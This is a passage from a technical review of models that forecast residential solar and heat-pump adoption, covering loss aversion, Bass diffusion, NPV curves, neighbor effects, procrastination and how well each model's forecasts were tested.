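(savings within the payback limit)^0.88 > 2.25 × (purchase cost)^0.88

The savings within the limit must therefore be at least 2.5 times the cost. A firm that would otherwise accept a five-year payback insists on two years, and would reject the median project in the audits, which paid back in 2.65 years. In the simulation, 81% of firms invest if they all maximize profit, and 20% invest if they all follow this rule. But the rule includes a payback limit as well as loss aversion, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to λ.

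The largest application is to home heating. Knobloch, Pollitt and colleagues (2017), in *Simulating the deep decarbonisation of residential heating*, describe a model called FTT:Heat, which covers 13 heating technologies in 59 regions that together make up the world. It has no loss aversion in its basic form. Households compare every pair of technologies by their cost over a lifetime, with future costs discounted at 9% a year. Costs vary between households, so some prefer a heat pump and others a gas boiler. To each cost the researchers add an "intangible" amount for everything else that households care about, such as inconvenience. The share of technology i then changes at the expense of technology j by

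ΔSᵢ = Sᵢ · Sⱼ · (Fᵢⱼ / τⱼ − Fⱼᵢ / τᵢ) · Δt

Sᵢ and Sⱼ are the current market shares, Fᵢⱼ is the fraction of households that prefer i to j, τ is the lifetime of each technology and Δt is the time step. Growth depends on the existing share because unfamiliar technologies have few installers and few satisfied owners to recommend them. Suppose heat pumps and boilers last equally long. If the fraction of households that prefer heat pumps falls from 70% to 60%, heat pumps gain market share from boilers only half as fast. A modest effect of loss aversion on preferences can therefore lead to a large difference in market shares after 30 years.

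Knobloch, Huijbregts and Mercure (2019), in *Modelling the effectiveness of climate policies*, added loss aversion to a model of heating in 59 regions. The simulated households give more weight to a technology's disadvantages, relative to a reference point, than to its advantages. Fewer of them choose renewable heating than in the model without loss aversion, and those who do tend to choose technologies that are less efficient but already common in their area. With loss aversion, a carbon tax of €200 per tonne cuts emissions about as much as a tax of €100 does without it.

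Loss aversion might double the carbon tax needed to make a heat pump attractive. Suppose a heat pump costs €2,500 more than a gas boiler, costs the same to run before tax and avoids three tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 20 years. At a discount rate of 9%, a tax of €91 per tonne makes the two equally attractive. If the household treats the extra €2,500 as a loss, with λ = 2 and no curvature, and the avoided tax as a gain, the gain has to be twice as large, which raises the required tax to €183. If the heat pump also saved €100 a year on energy, loss aversion would more than double the required tax, from €58 to €149.

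A purchase subsidy would be more effective for this household, because each euro off the price removes a loss. If the government paid half of the extra €2,500, a tax of €91 would again be enough. But if the household compares its gas bill with last year's, the carbon tax is also a loss. λ then multiplies both sides of the comparison, and a tax of €91 is enough without a subsidy. The doubling therefore depends on the assumption that households see a lower tax bill as a gain.

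The results for future taxes have not been tested as predictions. The 2017 model runs to 2050, and its authors describe their policies as scenarios. They used past data mainly to choose the intangible costs. They set these costs so that each technology's growth continues smoothly from the historical record, which ensures a good match at the start of the simulation.

These intangible costs also make it hard to add loss aversion afterwards. If households were slow to buy heat pumps in the past because they disliked the upfront cost, the intangible cost of heat pumps already includes that reluctance. A modeler who adds loss aversion without re-estimating the intangible costs counts that reluctance twice. If the modeler does re-estimate them, the models with and without loss aversion will match the past equally well but predict different effects of a tax. To choose between them, the modeler would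 need data, not used to estimate either model, on how households responded to a tax or subsidy.

### Why the same λ can speed up or slow down purchases

Loss aversion has opposite effects in the German solar model and the models in this section because their reference points differ. The table applies several reference points to the earlier example of a €10,000 solar system. The system's income is worth €13,081 today, or €1,308 less if the household waits until the tariff has fallen.

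| What the household compares with | What feels like a loss | Effect of a higher λ |
|---|---|---|
| Its bank balance, with the income in a separate account | Paying €10,000 | Fewer households buy |
| Its bank balance, with the income and cost combined | Nothing | None |
| This month's offer | Missing out on €1,308 by waiting | More households buy this month |
| A future in which it already owns solar panels | Not buying | More households buy |

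Loss aversion could both reduce the number of households that ever buy (first row) and make the remaining ones hurry (third row), but the first effect would weaken the second. With separate accounts and a curvature of 0.88, a household buys this system only if its λ is below about 1.27, so the people most afraid of missing the old tariff would not buy it. A modeler who believes that households see the price as a loss should therefore not use λ = 2.25 for those who rush to buy.

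Researchers could test this by measuring λ among people who bought solar just before a tariff cut, people who bought in ordinary months and people who considered solar but did not buy. If the price is the main loss, non-buyers should have the highest λ. If the German model explains the rush correctly, people who bought just before the cut should have a higher λ than other buyers. Because gambles measure λ poorly, the survey would need a very large sample.

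Schleich and colleagues suggest that governments could use this dependence on the reference point by presenting a failure to adopt as a loss. Loss-averse people deterred by the price would then have a stronger reason to buy. This may work, but an installer's sales pitch could then also reverse the sign of loss aversion's effect on adoption, even if λ, the price and the savings stay the same.

### Choosing the reference point in advance

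If researchers can choose the reference point after seeing the figures, prospect theory can explain either a rise or a fall in sales. They need a rule that sets the reference point before the purchases happen.

People may compare an offer with what they recently expected. A family that has never thought about solar expects to keep its €10,000, so spending it on panels feels like a loss. Once the family has a quote and plans to go ahead, it expects to own panels at the current tariff, so a delay feels like a loss. Loss aversion would then discourage people from starting to consider solar but hurry those who have nearly decided.

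The rule and the German formula also differ on the effect of advance notice, which data could test. If the government announces in September that the tariff will fall in January, households may be used to the lower figure by December and no longer feel the cut as a loss. The rule therefore predicts a smaller last-minute rush than after a surprise announcement. In the German formula, the length of the notice makes no difference.

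A researcher could also ask households, before they decide, what they expect to pay, what tariff they expect to get and what they would regret. But people may not describe their thinking accurately, so the experiment suggested earlier, in which installers describe the same prices in different ways, would be better evidence. Similar experiments are possible with ordinary households. Kirchler and Gottweis, in *Loss Aversion and Energy Conservation*, tested for loss aversion in electricity use by randomly assigning 1,233 households to groups. One group received only feedback, and another received incentives framed as gains.

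Before comparing the model with sales, the modeler would then have to write down a rule for setting the reference point, whether households combine the cost with the savings, and how far ahead they look. The same choices should apply in every year and for every policy. If they work for German tariff cuts but fail for a heat pump subsidy, the modeler cannot fix the model by switching reference points unless the rule calls for the switch.

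## How other models forecast household solar adoption

A ministry could forecast how many households will install solar next year without prospect theory, by extending the growth curve of recent years, estimating how many people buy at a given level of profit, or simulating households one by one. The German formula is worth using only if it predicts new installations better than these methods.

The best choice of model may depend on what the ministry wants to know. The formula's gain and loss terms mostly move purchases between months, so for forecasts of yearly totals it is effectively an ordinary profitability model. Most of the other models describe growth over years, and few are designed to predict a rush before a subsidy cut.

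### Growth by imitation

In 1969, the marketing researcher Frank Bass published a model of how new products spread. It needs only past sales. If N is the number of households that will ever buy and n is the number that already have,

new buyers per year = (p + q · n/N) · (N − n)

The innovation term p is the chance that a household buys regardless of what others do. The imitation term q · n/N grows with the share of households that have already bought.

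Suppose p is 0.002, q is 0.4, and 100,000 of a region's one million potential solar owners already have panels. Each remaining household then has a 4.2% chance of buying this year (0.002 + 0.4 × 0.1), which gives 37,800 new systems. Only 1,800 come from innovation. Next year the chance rises to 5.7%, which gives about 49,200 new systems. Annual sales keep growing until almost half the market has panels and then decline because too few households are left, so the total follows an S-shaped curve.

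Unlike the German formula, the Bass model allows for a market that fills up. But its basic version has no prices, subsidies or interest rates, so a tariff cut has no effect on its forecast. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion*, add that the model assumes everyone influences everyone else equally. They also cite an argument from earlier research that the model needs a lot of data from around the time growth takes off, by which point it is of limited use.

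Catalonia shows how well such a curve can fit, and how badly it can forecast. Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet (2026), in *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics*, used a register of systems installed between 2002 and May 2024 mainly to supply their owners' own power. They treated the 102,858 systems below 10 kW as residential. For the period since June 2016, their estimate of p is zero to four decimal places, which leaves only imitation and turns the Bass model into a logistic curve:

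n(t) = N / (1 + e^(−q(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date of fastest growth, which they put in late January 2023. They estimate that the market will be full at 118,600 systems. They describe this as only 6% above the current number, but that number includes systems of all sizes. Their estimate is 15% above the number of residential systems.

Callau-Boix and colleagues conclude that imitation is the main driver of adoption. The S-shaped adoption curve is weak evidence for this, because a steady fall in panel prices could produce the same shape. So could differences in how keen households are to adopt, although the researchers looked for such differences and found no clear evidence of them.

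The estimated limit is even less certain. Catalonia had 41 registered systems in late 2015, after a short burst of growth had stopped. A logistic curve fits those years very well and gives a limit of about 42 systems. By May 2024 there were more than 112,000. The newly estimated limit is about 12% of Catalonia's roughly one million residential buildings, and the curve doesn't explain why the other 88% would never get solar.

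Growth slowed in 2023 as electricity prices fell and a subsidy program ended, so the slowdown may be partly due to solar becoming a worse deal rather than to the market filling up. To study such influences, Callau-Boix and colleagues divided actual growth by the growth that the curve implies. This ratio was above 1 in late 2022 and early 2023. It lagged electricity prices by ten months (a rank correlation of 0.69) and Google searches for the price of electricity by two months (0.80). They infer that people's perception of prices matters more than the prices themselves. That is possible, but they chose the lags that gave the highest correlations, and their data covered less than three years, with only one large rise and fall.

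### Adoption at a given net present value

Another approach ignores past growth and asks how many people buy when solar is worth a certain amount. Williams, Carvalho and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical development of parsimonious model for international diffusion of residential solar*, collected yearly figures for Arizona, California, Massachusetts, Germany and Japan between 2005 and 2016. They calculated the average NPV of a system in each place and year, using the local lending rate as the discount rate, and fitted a single curve to all 47 data points:

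MW per million houses = 2,000 · [1 + erf((NPV − 7,100) / 4,110)]

The houses are detached homes that do not yet have solar, and NPV is in dollars per kilowatt. The error function, erf, rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape. It comes from the assumption that the NPV at which households become willing to buy follows a bell curve. The researchers fitted the values 7,100 and 4,110, and chose 2,000 so that the maximum would be one 4 kW system per house.

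| NPV per kW | MW per million houses | Share of houses that buy in a year, at 4 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| −$1,000 | 11 | 0.3% |
| $0 | 29 | 0.7% |
| $1,000 | 72 | 1.8% |
| $2,000 | 159 | 4.0% |

Some households buy solar panels at a loss, but most wait until the return is far above break-even. This is consistent with the high implicit discount rates that other researchers have found.

Places with very different subsidies and electricity prices lie close to one NPV curve without any local adjustment, which is impressive. The constant k in the German formula comes only from German installations, and another country would need its own. However, the NPV curve's typical error is 17 MW per million houses, more than half of what it predicts for a system that just breaks even.

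The data do not establish the upper part of the curve. An exponential curve fits almost as well as the S-shaped one, with a total squared error of 13,893 compared with 13,770, while a straight line fits much worse, at 22,186. The observations must therefore lie mostly where the S-curve is still getting steeper. At $7,100 per kilowatt, the formula predicts that half of all suitable houses would install solar within a year, which no installation industry could manage. The exponential curve's good fit gives some support to Klein and Deissenroth, who chose that shape for the response to excess returns.

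Williams and colleagues use the curve to show why subsidies become less efficient as solar gets cheaper. For 2016, they suppose that Germany and Japan, like California, paid owners the full retail price for all their power, and then add a subsidy of $0.50 per watt in each place. The government would spend $1.38 for each additional watt in California and $1.70 in Germany, where solar was already a better deal. This is because about 64% of the subsidized capacity in California and 71% in Germany would have been built anyway.

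In this model, a year's installations depend only on that year's net present value (NPV), so it cannot reproduce a rush to install before a subsidy cut. The researchers also did not test the curve on data they had not used to fit it. They could do this with their existing data by fitting the curve to four of the five places and predicting installations in the fifth.

### Neighbors and deadlines in Austin

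The model of Austin, Texas, by Souyris and colleagues combines profit with imitation. Like the Flemish model, it has households compare buying now with waiting, but it follows them individually and by quarter. The value of buying now is

u = ρ + α · NPV + γ · h + ξ + ε

where ρ is the general appeal of solar, h is the number of systems within a mile, ξ is the household's lasting attitude to solar and ε is a random influence that changes every quarter. The weight on NPV (α) depends on the value of the home, and the weight on neighbors (γ) on whether the area is urban, suburban or rural.

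The data include 42,384 homes that Souyris and colleagues considered suitable for solar, 2,724 of which had panels by 2013. Among homes worth more than $300,000, 21.4% had panels, compared with 2.8% of cheaper ones. Owners of the more expensive homes also responded about twice as strongly to each dollar of net present value.

For a suburban household in a cheaper home, one more system within a mile has the same estimated effect on adoption as about $170 more in NPV (0.0493 / 0.00029). For a similar rural household, the equivalent is about $420. The effect of one system is small, but 20 more systems near the suburban household would have the same effect as about $3,400 more in NPV.

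The researchers tested the model by fitting it to data up to early 2012 and predicting the number of adopters in each of the next five quarters. They projected costs and neighbors' installations instead of using the actual figures, so the test resembles a real forecast.

| Model | Average error, adopters per quarter |
|---|---|
| Full Austin model | 32 |
| Statistical model of each household's chance of adopting | 41 |
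| Households expect costs to change but not neighbors' choices | 48 |
| Households do not look ahead | 78 |
| Bass model | 106 |

This is the most informative comparison of solar models in this section, but it favors the winning model. Souyris and colleagues tried 30 versions of their model and picked the one with the lowest error in the same five quarters used in the comparison. Testing that version on a sixth quarter, not used to select it, would have been stricter. The Bass model was also at a disadvantage because adoption in Austin was at an early stage and had not yet begun to level off.

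The test also provides little evidence about how households respond to deadlines. When fitting the model, the researchers assumed that households predict next quarter's cost from this quarter's, using a simple rule in which costs drift slowly downward. But in their policy simulations, households know exactly when the rebate will end. The simulated rush before that date follows from the theory, and the five-quarter test does not confirm its size.

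In those simulations, which cover 56 quarters, the rebate keeps the household's cost at $1.34 per watt until it ends, after which the cost eventually reaches $2.49. Ending the rebate in quarter 48 leads to more installed capacity than ending it in quarter 52, and costs less. Ending it in quarter 36 saves the most carbon, because households install panels earlier. A rebate that never ends attracts fewer buyers than any rebate with an end date.

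Klein and Deissenroth treated the rush to install solar before a subsidy cut as a potentially troublesome side effect. In Austin the rush is an advantage, because each household that hurries adds visible panels that may persuade others. The best policy for reducing carbon emissions lowers the rebate in two large steps, because three smaller steps weaken the rush.

These results depend on the assumption that households deliberately wait for their neighbors. Under a permanent rebate, the model's less enthusiastic households wait until more panels appear nearby, so each delays the others. People may well follow their neighbors, but it seems doubtful that many postpone a purchase because they expect more neighbors to have solar next year. The researchers also fixed the discount rate at about 5% a year instead of estimating it. At the 15% estimated for Flanders, waiting would be less attractive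 and a permanent rebate might do better.

Souyris and colleagues note that actual installations at the end of 2017 were 7.4% below the number they simulated for their best policy, and see this as a sign that the model is credible. But Austin did not follow that policy, so the two numbers could differ even if the model were perfect.

### How much neighbors matter

Versions of the Austin model that include neighbors have errors of 32 to 49 adopters per quarter, compared with 68 to 86 for versions that don't. This is good evidence that the number of nearby systems helps predict adoption, but weaker evidence that neighbors persuade one another. The number of systems within a mile can only rise, so it may be a proxy for anything else that grew over the same years.

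*Rethinking the forecasting of innovation diffusion* (Cardol, Mignon and Lantz, 2025) reports the largest survey of solar owners. The survey went to 46,507 Swedish households that had applied for a solar subsidy between 2009 and 2021, and 16,888 replied. Respondents rated statements about the time before they bought, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
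|---|---|
| Solar was in line with my values | 6.2 |
| It could provide a good long-term return | 5.8 |
| It could pay off in the short term | 3.2 |
| I had several times spoken to someone who had solar | 2.6 |
| People important to me thought I should invest | 2.4 |
| I knew many people who had solar | 2.0 |

Most of these buyers apparently did not feel that many people around them had solar or that friends had pressured them to get it. Still, one convincing neighbor may be enough to persuade someone, and people often don't notice what influences them. Some buyers were also recalling a decision they had made more than a decade earlier.

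Cardol and colleagues surveyed only people who had at least applied for a subsidy, so their data cannot explain why people adopt solar. They instead try to explain how satisfied owners are, on the theory that satisfied owners recommend solar to others. Owners were more satisfied if solar fitted their needs and routines, and less satisfied if the installation had been complicated. The subsidy level had no significant direct effect. Average satisfaction scores were about 6.6 out of 7, so there was little variation to explain. The researchers do not forecast installations, though they present their work as a contribution to forecasting.

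### Procrastination in Italy

Households can also be slow to buy because they keep putting it off. Leocata, Livieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the householder solar panel consumer*, model this with four groups: households that have not thought about solar (C), informed ones (I), planners (P) and owners (G). Each letter stands for a share of all households, and the shares change as follows:

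dC/dt = −a · C · G

dI/dt = a · C · G − b · U′ · I

dP/dt = b · U′ · I − b · U · P

dG/dt = b · U · P

This is a Markov model, so a household's chance of moving to the next group depends only on its present group and current conditions, not on how long it has been there. Owners inform other households at a rate set by a. After that, the rates depend on profitability. U is the appeal of buying now, equal to (21 − payback time in years) / 20, and U′ is the appeal of a purchase planned for five years' time. If the payback time falls from 12 years to 8, U rises from 0.45 to 0.65 and planners buy 44% faster.

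The payback time in this model includes a bias toward the present. Households divide money that is k years away by 1 + 0.06k, and by somewhat less as solar becomes common. Suppose a system costs €10,000 and earns €750 a year for 20 years. A household buying today values that income at €9,654, which is less than the price. If it plans to buy in five years, it values the income at €8,037 and the price at €7,692, so the plan looks worthwhile. Five years later, the price is due immediately and the purchase looks like a loss again.

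The payback-time model gives a different explanation from loss aversion for why households turn down profitable solar systems. In the model, households hesitate because they must pay before they save, even if they don't feel losses more strongly than gains. The model does not explain why purchases surge before a subsidy cut, because a household's chance of buying depends on the current payback time, not next year's.

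Leocata and colleagues fitted the two rates and the strength of the bias to the first two-thirds of the Italian data for 2007 to 2020, then compared the model with the remaining third. The match looks good in their graph, but they don't report the size of the error. They also had to assume starting numbers for 2007, and chose 100 informed households and 10 planning households for every owner. Other choices change the fitted values.

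They then simulated several policies up to 2026:

| Change from 2020 | Effect on the number of systems by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Panel systems cost half as much | +17% |
| Panel systems cost 50% more | −9% |
| Subsidy that shortens the payback time as much as halving the price | +10% |
| Households pay 18 months later | +24% |
| Owners are ten times as influential | +93% |

The subsidy raises adoption less than the price cut does because it arrives later and biased households discount it. This matches evidence from Flanders that upfront money attracts more buyers.

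The result for delayed payment is hard to reconcile with the model's equations. A delay of 18 months divides the price by about 1.09, so households should treat it like a discount of roughly 8%. It is unclear how this could attract more buyers than halving the price. The last row mainly shows how sensitive the model is, because no known policy makes owners ten times as influential.

Leocata and colleagues do not compare their simulations with actual installations from 2020 to 2023, because the pandemic and the war in Ukraine made those years abnormal. That is reasonable for a study of how policies differ, but a ministry that had relied on the model in 2020 would still have been affected by its forecast errors in those years.

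### Simulated households and the problem of testing

Agent-based models simulate each household separately, with its own income, roof and contacts, and add up the purchases. A modeler can give the households almost any decision rule, including prospect theory. This freedom makes the models realistic but also easy to adjust until they match past adoption.

Zhang and Vorobeychik reviewed 43 studies that used real data to model how innovations spread, from farming methods to phone apps. They found that researchers often tuned their models to match total adoption, even though many combinations of settings can produce the same total. Few researchers then tested their models on separate data, and fewer still on data from a later period. Few checked both the total and the individual decisions, so a model could get the total right while being wrong about who would adopt. The review recommends fitting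 a model to earlier data, then testing its predictions of both total adoption and individual decisions on later data.

Their example of good practice is a model of solar adoption in San Diego that they built with colleagues. It uses machine learning on household characteristics and past purchases to estimate each household's chance of buying solar, and then simulates the whole area. They fitted it to the earlier data, and it predicted later adoption well, both in total and for individual households. They also rebuilt an earlier agent-based model and tuned it to total adoption in San Diego, as its creators had done elsewhere. The comparison strongly suggested that tuning a model to total adoption makes it fit the past too closely.

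SDG&E's *Demonstration of Methodology and Tools for Estimating Propensity for Customer Adoption* (2017) combines a Bass model with machine learning for 118 ZIP codes in the San Diego area. The combined model closely reproduces past adoption, and the project team thought that forecasts for single ZIP codes seemed possible, but it advised the utility not to adopt the method commercially without more groundwork.

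Some later studies meet part of the 2016 review's standard. The Austin and Italian studies set aside their most recent data for testing but compared only totals. Callau-Boix and colleagues judge their Catalan curve mainly by how well it fits the years they used to estimate it.

### The models side by side

| Model | Main inputs | Fitted parameters | Time step | Peer effects | Rush before an announced cut | Test on unseen data |
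|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Deissenroth, Germany | Tariffs, system prices, bond yields | 1 | Month | No | Yes | None |
| Callau-Boix and colleagues, Catalonia | Past installations | 3 | Continuous | Yes, the same for everyone | No | None reported |
| Williams and colleagues, five regions | NPV, number of detached houses | 2 | Year | No | No | None |
| Souyris and colleagues, Austin | Household records, costs, rebates | 7, plus cost and neighbor trends | Quarter | Yes, within a mile | Yes, in simulations | Five quarters, also used to choose the version |
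| Leocata and colleagues, Italy | Payback times, past adoption | 3 | Continuous, with yearly payback times | Yes, the same for everyone | No | Last third of the record, as a graph |
| Agent-based models in Zhang and Vorobeychik | Surveys, household or sales data | Varies | Varies | Usually | Depends on the rules | Uncommon |
| Cardol and colleagues, Sweden | Survey answers, subsidies, interest rates | Many | One survey | Yes, as reported by owners | No | None; explains satisfaction |

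None of these studies tests the German formula and another model on the same data. Their published scores do not show which model forecasts better either, because each study uses a different measure. Klein and Deissenroth report a correlation for monthly installations in a whole country, Williams and colleagues report an error in megawatts per million houses, and Souyris and colleagues report an error in adopters per quarter in one city.

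Klein and Deissenroth's data and those of Williams and colleagues both cover Germany from 2006 to 2014, so their models would be easy to compare first. A researcher could fit Klein and Deissenroth's formula and the NPV curve to the years up to 2010, then add up the formula's monthly predictions for each year and compare them with the curve. Adding a Bass model fitted to the same years would show whether information on prices and tariffs improves either model's predictions. For the monthly peaks, the waiting model without loss aversion would be a better comparison.
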